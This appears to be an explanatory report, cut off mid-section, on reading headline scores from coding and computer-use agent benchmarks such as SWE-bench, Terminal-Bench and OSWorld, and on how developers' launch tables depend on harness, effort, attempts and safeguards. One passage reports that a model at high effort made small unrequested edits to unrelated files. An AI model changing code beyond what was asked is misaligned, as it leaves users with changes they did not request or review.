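# Interpreting headline results on coding and computer-use agent benchmarks

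## How a coding or computer-use benchmark produces a score

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks and a program that grades the results. An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it reads the task, calls a tool such as a terminal or a mouse and keyboard, reads the output, and repeats until it stops. Coding tasks mostly involve repairing or extending existing software, while computer-use tasks involve getting something done in ordinary desktop programs, such as a spreadsheet or a browser. The score is the percentage of tasks whose results the grader accepted, and AI developers publish these scores when they announce new models. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, and 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a computer-use benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and 78.7%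 on the same two benchmarks.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the first of a family of coding benchmarks, built its problems from the public records of software projects on GitHub, a website where programmers keep their projects' code. A project's code and its history form a repository. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature files an issue, a short written report. Someone then proposes a code change to resolve the issue, called a pull request, and a maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, merges or rejects it. Careful contributors include tests in the pull request, which are small programs that run the code and check that it gives the right result. A merged pull request that closes an issue and includes tests therefore provides a problem (the issue), a reference solution (the code change) and a way to check other solutions (the tests).

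### One task from start to finish

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a task short enough to follow in full. A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The function should have turned the text into a mathematical expression, but Python stopped with an error because the variable `kern` had no value yet. A contributor fixed the bug and added a line to SymPy's tests to check that `kernS` returns the right expression for that text.

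To turn the pull request into a task, Jimenez and colleagues' software splits it in two. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path become the test patch, and all other changes become the reference patch, also called the gold patch. The software then rolls the repository back to the commit (the saved state of the code) on which the contributor built the fix. The title and text of the issue become the problem statement. Comments written after work on the fix began are left out because they might reveal the answer. The software then installs the old version of the project, adds the new tests and runs them before and after applying the reference patch. If no test changes from fail to pass, the software discards the candidate because it has no test for grading a fix.

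The agent receives the problem statement and the rolled-back code, but not the reference patch or the tests that decide its score. On the `kernS` task, an agent would typically search for the function, reproduce the crash, edit a few lines, run the example again and stop. Its patch is the difference between the code it was given and the code it leaves behind.

To grade the agent's patch, the software installs a clean copy of the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. If the patch is malformed, the software tries to repair its formatting. If the patch still does not apply, the task scores zero.

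When Jimenez and colleagues tested models in 2023, a search program picked out some files, and the model read them with the issue and wrote a patch in a single pass, rather than working in a loop as later agents do. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

### Two groups of tests and no partial credit

The two trial runs sort the hidden tests into groups. Tests that fail on the old code but pass with the reference patch are labeled FAIL_TO_PASS, and they check whether the agent fixed the reported problem. Tests that pass in both runs are labeled PASS_TO_PASS, and they check whether the agent broke anything else. The median SWE-bench task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. The grader ignores tests that fail even with the reference patch.

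A patch resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes. A test missing from the log counts as a failure. The headline figure, the resolve rate, is the share of tasks that an agent resolves.

A patch scores zero unless it fixes the whole issue and breaks nothing else. Jimenez and colleagues name five kinds of failure. A patch can fix the issue but break something else ("Breaking Resolved"), fix part of the issue and break nothing ("Partially Resolved"), or fix part and break something else ("Work in Progress"). It can also have no effect ("No-Op"), or leave the issue unsolved and make the code worse ("Regression"). In one of their examples, Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, formatted a heading wrongly when a particular setting was on. The model edited the right function, but its code behaved as if the setting were always on. The patch failed a hidden test that runs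 with the setting off, so the attempt scored zero.

The strict rule makes sense because a maintainer would not normally merge a change that repairs one function and breaks another. But it gives a patch that passes 51 of 52 tests the same score as one that does nothing, so the resolve rate can rise because agents finish work they had previously almost finished.

The rule also makes the grade depend entirely on the tests. If the tests check too little, the grader passes a wrong or incomplete patch (a false acceptance). If they require something the issue never mentioned, it fails a correct patch (a false rejection). Jimenez and colleagues cautioned that passing tests does not guarantee good code, because the models' patches were often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones.

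### The main benchmarks

For the original SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and touched test files. The trial runs cut this to 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests. These tasks are a lopsided sample of Python programming, with 850 from Django, a framework for building websites, and 11 from Flask, a smaller one. The typical reference patch changes about 15 lines in a single function.

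SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in 2024 with the original team, after finding that some tasks looked hard or impossible to solve as written. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task for vague issue text and for tests that would reject a valid fix, and OpenAI dropped the task if any of them saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks. From the rest, OpenAI chose 500, including as many as possible that the developers expected to take more than an hour and picking the others at random. Verified became the standard coding benchmark in model announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination (models' exposure in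 training to the tasks or their solutions) as the reasons.

The company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to be harder and less exposed. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three parts:

- a public set of 731 tasks, open to everyone, from 11 open-source repositories
- a held-out set of 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories, which Scale AI keeps unpublished as a later check on the public set
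- a private set of 276 tasks from 18 closed repositories that belong to startups, for which it publishes scores but not tasks

The open-source projects all use copyleft licences, which Deng and colleagues expected to discourage AI developers from training on the code. The tasks come from pairs of consecutive commits, so a task doesn't have to start from an issue. The benchmark excludes trivial edits, and the average reference patch changes 107 lines across 4.1 files.

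Pro also gives the agent a more detailed task description than its predecessors did. People rewrote each problem statement and added a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on particular names, a description of the interface. One task is to let Open Library, a catalogue of books, fetch missing data from Google Books. The requirements specify the name of the function that fetches the data, the file it belongs in, and what it should do if Google returns two matches. Without these details, an agent could write a working feature and still fail because it chose a different name. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of tasks with the full description and 8.4% with the problem statement alone, a drop they attribute to tests that accept only a narrow range of solutions. A Pro score therefore measures how well an agent builds to a detailed specification much more than how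 well it works out what somebody wants.

Terminal-Bench covers command-line work more broadly, including system administration, data analysis, security and training models. People write its tasks by hand. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with an instruction, a container (a sealed, reproducible software environment), a set of tests and a worked solution. Its makers replace the tasks fairly often. Merrill and Shaw explained in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (2025) that the first version had needed better checking. One task involved downloading from YouTube, and because YouTube's defences against bots kept changing, a solution could work one day and fail the next.

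A benchmark score depends on which version of the benchmark was used. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in R&D World's table, while the best result on version 3.0 was 43.5%, by Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The two versions have different tasks, so these scores don't show which model is better.

OSWorld is the computer-use benchmark in most announcements. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 369 tasks on a real desktop system inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that software can reset to a saved state. The agent gets an instruction and a screenshot, then replies with a mouse or keyboard action. It gets a new screenshot after each action until it declares the task finished or impossible or reaches a step limit. A script written for the task then checks the final state of the machine, for instance whether the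 browser still holds cookies from Amazon. Some scripts can award partial credit, unlike the SWE-bench grader. OSWorld-Verified is a repaired edition from July 2025.

### One attempt, inside a harness

Deng and colleagues report the resolve rate as "pass@1", meaning that the agent gets one attempt at each task and its submission is final. During that attempt, it may take dozens of steps and write and run its own tests. Evaluators sometimes repeat the whole benchmark and average the results, which still estimates pass@1. Pass@5 is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in five attempts. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task on each attempt would score 50% on pass@1 and about 97% on pass@5.

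A language model cannot open a file or click a button by itself. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools, carries out its actions and enforces limits on turns, time and cost. (Some publications also use "harness" for the software that does the grading.) SWE-bench compares models using mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness that runs a simple loop and gives the model only a command line. The full SWE-bench leaderboard instead ranks whole systems, including some that make several attempts at a task and review them.

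A score depends on both the model and the harness. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's results on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% with different harnesses. The set of tasks can also differ between scores reported for the same benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI says on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that it uses only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it has validated on its own computers. The XLANG team, which maintains OSWorld, lets evaluators skip eight tasks that depend on Google Drive.

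### How far chance can move a score

Give the same agent another 500 issues of the same kind and its score will change somewhat. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible tasks. The quantity of interest is the success rate over that whole population, and the score is an estimate of it. If p is the score as a fraction and n the number of tasks, the standard error of the estimate is

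√( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For 500 tasks at 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 0.018, and the interval is about 3.5 percentage points each way. The same sum for other cases, with one attempt per task:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 80% | ±3.5 points |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 731 | 60% | ±3.6 points |
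| SWE-bench Pro, private set | 276 | 47% | ±5.9 points |
| OSWorld-Verified | 361 | 85% | ±3.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 80% | ±8.3 points |

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard reports scores with a margin of error. It lists GPT-5.4 at 59.10 ± 3.56, which matches the 95% margin that the binomial formula gives for 731 tasks. Most announcements give only the percentage.

The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks from the same repository probably are not, because an agent that handles Django's code well on one task will tend to do so on others. Miller shows how to correct the standard error for this clustering. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, where many questions shared a passage, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. The correction may not be as large for coding tasks, but the intervals in the table are more likely too narrow than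 too wide.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise in a score: a model can answer the same question differently each time, and the benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have included. Averaging over many runs reduces only the first. An error bar based only on the spread between repeated runs therefore understates the uncertainty about general skill, and Wang criticizes the Terminal-Bench paper for using one.

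Comparing two models requires a different calculation. Suppose model A resolves 400 of 500 tasks and model B resolves 380, a gap of four points. Using only the two totals and treating them as independent gives an interval of ±5.1 points around the gap, so the gap could easily be due to luck. But both models attempted the same tasks, and the tasks that both solved or both failed don't favour either model. Suppose A alone solved 50 tasks and B alone solved 30. The evidence for a difference is how unevenly those 80 tasks split, and using it narrows the interval to ±3.5 points around the gap, so the interval no longer includes zero.

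This is a paired comparison, which both Miller and Wang recommend. It requires results for each task, which a headline table does not contain. Readers without those results can use Wang's rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of a single score. Wang drew this rule from many pairs of models on SWE-bench Verified and other benchmarks. By that rule, Claude Fable 5's 10.8-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro is well beyond chance, but its 1.6-point lead on OSWorld-Verified is not.

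### From a score to a claim about ability

A score of 80% on the public set of SWE-bench Pro means that one model, run in one harness under one set of limits, submitted patches that passed the required tests on about 585 of the set's 731 tasks. People who quote the figure usually mean that the model can do a certain share of a software engineer's work. That conclusion requires several further inferences, and any one of them can be wrong even if the others are right.

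For a headline score to reflect how well an agent will perform in use, passing the tests has to mean that the patch solves the problem. The agent has to work out the solution rather than recall it from training or find it in the environment. The result has to hold up under a different harness, or at least the harness has to resemble the one a user will have. A claim that one model beats another also requires that both ran under comparable conditions.

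The next step is to generalize from these tasks to others like them. The confidence interval covers only this step, and it is calculated as if the tasks were drawn at random, when they were selected through a series of filters. SWE-bench contains only problems that somebody wrote down and somebody else fixed, and each fix had to come with a test that a machine can run. This excludes problems that nobody could state clearly and changes whose quality only a person could judge.

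The last inference is from performance on tasks of this kind to performance in a job. In a job, the request may be vague, the engineer may have to ask what it means, there is no hidden test to show when the work is done, and a colleague has to read the change and work with it afterwards.

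## Results that developers publish about their own models

AI developers usually release a model with a launch table that has a row for each benchmark and a column for each model. They put the details of the tests in a longer document, the system card, which also covers the model's risks and safeguards. Most people see the scores second-hand, without those details. Less than an hour after Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2, Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported "new high scores on a variety of third-party benchmarks".

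Outsiders wrote many of those benchmarks, but the developer runs some of them itself, and the benchmark's owner runs others. Figures for rival models often come from the rivals' own announcements. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the previous model in the series, Anthropic ran most of that model's evaluations in-house and generally took other companies' figures from their publications or from public leaderboards.

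### The Claude Fable 5.2 launch table

Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on November 9, 2026. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos is for organizations that Anthropic has approved for work in those fields.

The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* covers 14 benchmarks. It compares the new model with two older ones from Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and the cheaper Opus 5.5, and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Seven of the rows:

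| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 (new) | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to existing software) | 49.1% | 32.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (very long engineering projects) | 69.9% | 56.3% | 62.3% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 74.6% | 52.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
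| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 89.3% | 83.5% | 87.2% | 79.5% | 81.5% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 31.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 41.3% | 17.9% | 21.3% | 20.8% | – |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3% | 61.7% | 67.6% | 61% | – |

According to the text under the table, Anthropic's models ran with their safeguards on and every model ran at its highest available reasoning effort, "unless otherwise noted". Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks and therefore how much it costs to run. There are many exceptions. On FrontierCode, the two Fable models ran at "xhigh" effort, one step below the maximum, and Gemini ran at medium. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 ran at high effort.

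The cybersecurity row has the most exceptions. The scores in the two Fable columns are from Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5 ran without safeguards. OpenAI's 61% is from a different model, GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic says in a footnote that each company's scores on this benchmark come from its own set of tasks. It is therefore hard to conclude much from the 15-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, because the scores come from different models on different tasks.

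Gemini 4 Carbon has no score on seven of the 14 benchmarks. On three of the 14, no rival model has a score, so Anthropic's new model leads only Anthropic's older ones. The footnotes list one benchmark, a robotics test called RoboDojo, as run internally, but don't include who ran the others.

The table also includes losses. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on AutomationBench. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, Opus 5.5 is rated higher than Fable 5.2 (1800 against 1785) when judges compare the finished documents.

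The size of the improvement depends heavily on which older model is the baseline. On FrontierCode, Fable 5.2 gained 16.7 points over Fable 5.1 but only 3.6 over Opus 5.5. On OSWorld 2.1, it gained 5.8 points over Fable 5.1 and 2.1 over Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1 is the predecessor by name, but Opus 5.5 came out three weeks later and, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 on many evaluations. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5 and found minimal gains on some benchmarks and large ones on others. He singled out the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5.2 gained at least 20 points over every other model in the table.

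None of the 14 rows has a margin of error. For Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks, Anthropic put the standard error at 3.5 to 4.5 points for earlier models, even with ten or more runs of every task. If the standard error is about the same for Fable 5.2, the 22-point gain over Fable 5.1 is well beyond chance. The 6.5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is not well beyond chance by Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons.

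### Which benchmarks and measures appear

The SWE-bench Pro score was one of the main numbers at the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model gives 80.0% for Fable 5, 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 81.2%. The November launch table has no row for SWE-bench Pro, and Anthropic doesn't explain the omission there.

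The omission may have an innocent explanation. A gain of 1.2 points over a whole model generation suggests that the benchmark had stopped separating Anthropic's best models, and many of its tasks have flaws, as the next section explains. SWE-bench Verified had also dropped out after Fable 5 scored 95% on it in June. But replacing benchmarks makes progress harder to follow. No coding or computer-use benchmark appears in the same edition in all three of the June, September and November tables. For computer use, the tables moved from OSWorld-Verified to OSWorld 2.0 and then to an "offline set" of OSWorld 2.1. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0 and 83.5% on the offline set, so a reader who compared scores across the two editions would credit a model with 5.6 points that came from the change of test.

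Anthropic's reporting of FrontierCode results looks selective, and it may be. In June, Fable 5 led on FrontierCode by a wide margin, and the system card's summary table included the benchmark. In September, Fable 5.1 scored slightly below Fable 5 (63.6% against 64.9% on one set of tasks, 50.9% against 53.5% on another), and the summary table omitted FrontierCode. In November, Fable 5.2 led, and FrontierCode was the table's first row. However, Anthropic gave the September scores in the text and explained the decline at length. The September table also omitted two coding benchmarks on which Fable 5.1 had done best, and it included several on which Fable 5.1 lost to an older or rival model.

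News reports are usually too short to include exceptions to a developer's general claims. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeated Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.1 improved on the June release "across coding and multi-step knowledge work". This fairly describes most of the coding results, but not the FrontierCode result.

A developer can also choose among several scores on a single benchmark. FrontierCode had a "Main" set of tasks and a harder "Diamond" subset. Fable 5 scored 46.3% on Main, about 1.8 times GPT-5.5's 25.5%. On Diamond, it scored 29.3%, about five times GPT-5.5's 5.7%. The gap in percentage points is similar on both sets, but the Diamond ratio makes GPT-5.5 look far weaker. Anthropic put the Diamond scores in its summary table.

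The choice matters even more on OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 long computer-use tasks, each with a series of weighted checkpoints. The partial score is the average credit an agent earned per task, while the strict score is the share of tasks on which it passed every checkpoint. In September, Anthropic reported a partial score of 77.9% and a strict score of 41.7% for Fable 5.1 on the same runs. The November table has only the partial score, so its 89.3% does not mean that Fable 5.2 finished 89.3% of the tasks.

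### Harness, effort, attempts and excluded tasks

The developer also chooses the harness. For Fable 5's run on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic switched from Terminus-2 to mini-SWE-agent. At xhigh effort, agents in Terminus-2 timed out 2.7 times as often because of how that harness waits for commands to finish. Anthropic also tripled the normal memory limit. Both changes have a sensible purpose, since a timeout caused by the harness is weak evidence about the model, but they make the new scores not comparable with Anthropic's earlier ones. To keep the comparison with its previous model fair, Anthropic also reported Opus 4.8's results under the new conditions.

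More effort generally costs more money. On a benchmark made by Cursor, a coding tool company, Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% at maximum effort and 68.0% at medium effort, where each task cost $3.53. Artificial Analysis's page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the newer model at 44 minutes and $26.54 per task on the company's general intelligence test, the highest cost of 73 models. A customer may not want to pay that. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic advises developers to start most tasks with Opus 5.5 at medium effort, while the launch table shows Opus 5.5 at maximum effort on every row.

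More effort does not always raise the score. On FrontierCode 1.1, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. At higher settings, it sometimes made small, unrequested changes, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file, and the grader fails any patch that touches files outside the task. In Anthropic's November table, Fable 5.1's score of 32.4% on version 2.0 was measured at xhigh effort. If version 2.0 has the same rule, Fable 5.1 might have scored higher at medium effort, which would shrink the 16.7-point gain. But xhigh may have been its best setting on the new tasks.

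Counting attempts differently can change a score by more than a typical gap between models. Anthropic published three figures for Fable 5 on Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and data tasks that agents carry out with software tools. Over three attempts at each task, the model averaged 61.7%, solved 68.5% of the tasks at least once, and solved 55.6% all three times. Some tables also count several agents working together as one attempt, which also raises scores. On BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team.

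Developers sometimes leave out tasks they consider broken. Without a fixed rule, a developer could drop tasks after seeing which ones its model failed. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests. This rule seems fair because it doesn't depend on how any model performed. For a benchmark of legal work, Anthropic removed 16 of 1,251 tasks for defective data and said it had chosen them before testing.

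Scores also depend on how crashed runs are counted. On a later edition of Toolathlon, the official harness sometimes crashed and produced no output. The public leaderboard counts those runs as failures, but Anthropic does not. Opus 4.8 scored 76.2% on the leaderboard, while Anthropic reported 79.9%. Most of the difference comes from 11 empty runs out of 324.

### Copied and rerun figures for rival models

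For the June table, Anthropic averaged five runs of its own models at maximum effort and copied rivals' scores from their system cards or from leaderboards. GPT-5.5's 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro is one of the copied scores, so the 21.4-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 includes any difference in how the two companies ran the test. Copying also explains some of the blanks in launch tables. GPT-5.5 has no SWE-bench Verified score in the June table because OpenAI no longer reports one.

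The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent and got 81%. Anthropic ran the same configuration on its own computers and got 83%. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, and Anthropic put this highest figure in its table. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic had no mini-SWE-agent result and used the best score on the leaderboard, 70.7% with Google's harness. Giving each rival its best available result is generous, but it means that the models in the row did not share a harness.

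For RoboDojo, Anthropic ran the other companies' models in the same harness as its own, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. A shared harness prevents unfairness caused by differences between harnesses, but it may favor the model whose maker set it up.

GPT-5.5's scores on Terminal-Bench span only 2.4 points across the three setups. The spread was wider on OfficeQA Pro, which tests reasoning over old US Treasury documents. Mythos 5 scored 67.1% in Anthropic's harness, which supplied the documents as extracted text. Fable 5, the same underlying model, scored 57.9% when Databricks, the benchmark's owner, supplied them as images. A 21-point gap on SWE-bench Pro is probably too large for setup alone to explain, but the table doesn't show how much of it would remain under identical conditions.

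Rows with the same name in different companies' launch tables may not describe the same test. OpenAI and Google make their own choices about how to build their tables, and Anthropic's notes describe some of them. On BenchCAD, a test of reconstructing engineering parts from images, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on all 17,900 files, while Anthropic ran its models on a random 1,000. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, OpenAI used its own grader, while Anthropic used Opus 4.8 as the grader.

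### Scores with safeguards switched on

Fable's safeguards include classifiers, programs that check for requests about dangerous subjects. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model usually takes over, so Fable's benchmark score can partly reflect another model's work.

Anthropic ran Fable 5 five times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, for a total of 445 trials. In 20.9% of the trials, or about 93, Fable 5's safeguards intervened and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. The combined score was 84.3%. Mythos 5, without those safeguards, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%. The combined score is closer to what a customer would get, but the Mythos 5 score is a better guide to what the model can do.

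In September, Anthropic gave both kinds of score for Terminal-Bench 4.0: 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributed the 5.1-point difference to safeguards lowering the score on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Safeguards could plausibly have this effect, since the tasks include physics simulation and formal proofs, and harmless work can set off a classifier. The size of the effect is less certain, because each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, which makes the difference only about twice its own standard error if the two scores are treated as independent.

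On OSWorld 2.0, no second model took over when safeguards intervened, and both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on those tasks, according to Anthropic's chart caption. Fable 5 also scored zero on such tasks in AutomationBench, but Fable 5.1 did not, because another Claude model finished them. Anthropic reported a substantial gain on AutomationBench, from 17.05% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1. Part of that gain may have come from no longer scoring zero on tasks where safeguards intervened.

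A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose the safeguards stopped a share s of Fable 5's tasks, and Fable 5 would have done as well on those as on the rest. Its score without the zeros would then have been

17.05% / (1 − s)

The caption doesn't give s, the share of tasks that the safeguards stopped. If it were 20.9%, as on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the corrected score would be 21.6%, and about 4.5 points of the 14.4-point gain would disappear. The whole gain would disappear only if the safeguards had stopped about 46% of the tasks. That seems unlikely for ordinary business workflows, so most of the improvement is probably real.

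The OSWorld comparison has a subtler version of the problem. Both models scored zero when the safeguards intervened, but Anthropic had adjusted Fable 5.1's classifiers to raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Some of the increase in the partial score, from 72.9% to 77.9%, could therefore come from fewer interruptions. That part of the increase would be just as useful to a customer, but it would not show that the model had become better at using a computer.

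Safeguards can also make a new model look worse than it is. On the later edition of Toolathlon, Fable 5.1 ran with its safeguards on, while the older models ran with theirs off. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% and Mythos 5 scored 79.3%. Safeguard classifiers ended four of Fable 5.1's 324 trials, which lowered its score by at most 1.2 points. In 11 other trials, another model did some or all of the work.

Anthropic also often does the opposite in its tables, showing scores without safeguards for a product that has them. In the November table, Fable 5.2's column shows Mythos 5.2's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks and one protein design benchmark. Anthropic labels these as Mythos 5.2's scores, but an ordinary user of Fable 5.2 would often get an answer from a weaker model on this kind of work. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves, so an outside evaluator's score may depend on whether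 the evaluator did. Artificial Analysis deals with this by naming the configuration it tested "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)".

### Benchmarks owned by sellers of coding tools

Two of the coding benchmarks in Anthropic's documents belong to companies that sell coding agents. Cursor owns CursorBench, and Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, owns FrontierCode.

Cursor builds its tasks from its staff's work and customers' use of its product, and runs each model in the harness that customers use. It measures the scores and the cost of each task itself, so a developer has no say in the harness or the number of attempts. The tasks should resemble what Cursor's users ask for, including requests that nobody would have written up as a clear GitHub issue. They are also less likely than tasks from public repositories to be in a model's training data.

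Those advantages come with less transparency. Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench's tasks and tests, so outsiders could look for mistakes in them. Tasks drawn from customers' work are much harder to publish. Anthropic describes CursorBench without giving the number of tasks or a margin of error, which makes it difficult to judge Fable 5.1's 2.9-point lead over Fable 5. The benchmark also changes, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. Fable 5 scored 72.9% in June and 70.5% on the version in use in September. Comparing its June score with Fable 5.1's 73.4% would make the lead look like only 0.5 points.

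Cursor's incentives are mixed. It needs accurate rankings to decide which models to offer its users, but it also gets publicity when an AI developer cites its benchmark at a launch.

FrontierCode is easier to assess because more is known about how Cognition made it. Its 150 tasks are based on real pull requests in open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks, and Cognition's researchers reviewed each one and solved a random subset by hand to check that the tasks were fair. A patch has to pass hidden tests. The grader then scores its quality against a list of weighted criteria, and a language model judges some of these, such as whether the agent wrote the tests the task required. Since the original pull requests are public, FrontierCode does not have the same protection against contamination as CursorBench.

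In June, the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions pointed out that the Diamond score involved a conflict of interest, because Cognition was evaluating a model from Anthropic, which competes with it for the same customers. The consultancy added that this did not automatically disqualify the result. A competitor would have little reason to flatter Fable 5, so the suspicion seems stronger when a benchmark owner tests its own product. It is also unclear whether Cognition ran all of the tests. In September, Anthropic said it had tried an extra instruction to keep Fable 5.1's patches brief but reported the scores without it, which suggests that Anthropic was running the benchmark itself.

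The owner probably has more influence over what counts as good work. Cognition designed FrontierCode around patches that a project could merge without human edits, which a company selling an autonomous agent has good reason to care about. Failing a patch that changes an unrelated file makes sense for that purpose. A programmer who reviews every change might accept or even welcome an extra comment in the documentation. Fable 5.1's decline at high effort reflects a real change in its behaviour, but how much it matters depends on whose preferences the grader is based on.

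### The case for self-reported results

The developer usually knows best which harness its model works well in, how much effort a task needs and what a broken run looks like. An outsider who chooses a poor setting may get a score that reflects that choice rather than the model's ability. For example, someone had to investigate the timeouts in Terminus-2 before the scores meant much.

Developers can also run each task more times. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic ran most models 15 times on each task, while the public leaderboard used five runs. Anthropic measured 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, close to the leaderboard's 51.8% and 44.5%. This is only one benchmark, but it counts against the idea that developers' figures are routinely inflated. A later section covers independent reruns in more detail.

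A developer with the transcripts of every run can also find faults in the grading. Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. Anthropic read the transcripts of failed attempts and found valid solutions that the hidden tests had rejected, including some that checked their inputs more carefully than the task required. It did not adjust the score. Reviewing only failed attempts biases the estimate of the true score upward, because it can reveal valid solutions that were rejected but not faulty ones that were accepted.

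The strongest practical argument for self-reported results is that they are often the only numbers available when people first have to decide whether to use a model. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, noted that no independent evaluator had yet published a SWE-bench Pro score for Fable 5 and that the only figure came from Anthropic. The consultancy got that figure slightly wrong, quoting 80.3%, which was Mythos 5's score.

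Early access for outsiders can partly fill the gap. Anthropic let some customers test Fable 5 before its release and published their feedback on the launch page, though a company is unlikely to publish much negative feedback there. The company Mercor also got early access and ran the model on APEX-SWE, its own software engineering benchmark. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives scores of 65.5% ± 6.2 for Fable 5, 45.3% ± 6.3 for Opus 4.8 and 40.8% ± 6.5 for GPT-5.5. The models rank in the same order as in Anthropic's SWE-bench Pro results. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is nearly twice as large on APEX-SWE, at 20.2 points against 10.8, but Mercor ran Opus 4.8 at high effort, which is below the maximum.

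## What the coding tasks contain and how many are flawed

A carefully run benchmark can still give a misleading score if its tasks cover only a narrow kind of programming, or if their hidden tests reject good patches or accept bad ones. Several groups have read the tasks to look for these problems.

### Small repairs to well-known Python projects

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for Epoch AI, analyses the benchmark's 500 tasks. They come from 12 Python projects, but nearly half are from Django and more than 80% are from the five largest projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are new features and 4% are refactorings, which reorganize code without changing what it does.

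Most of the fixes are short. The developers who screened the tasks for OpenAI in 2024 also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. Brand and Denain compared those estimates with the size of the reference patches:

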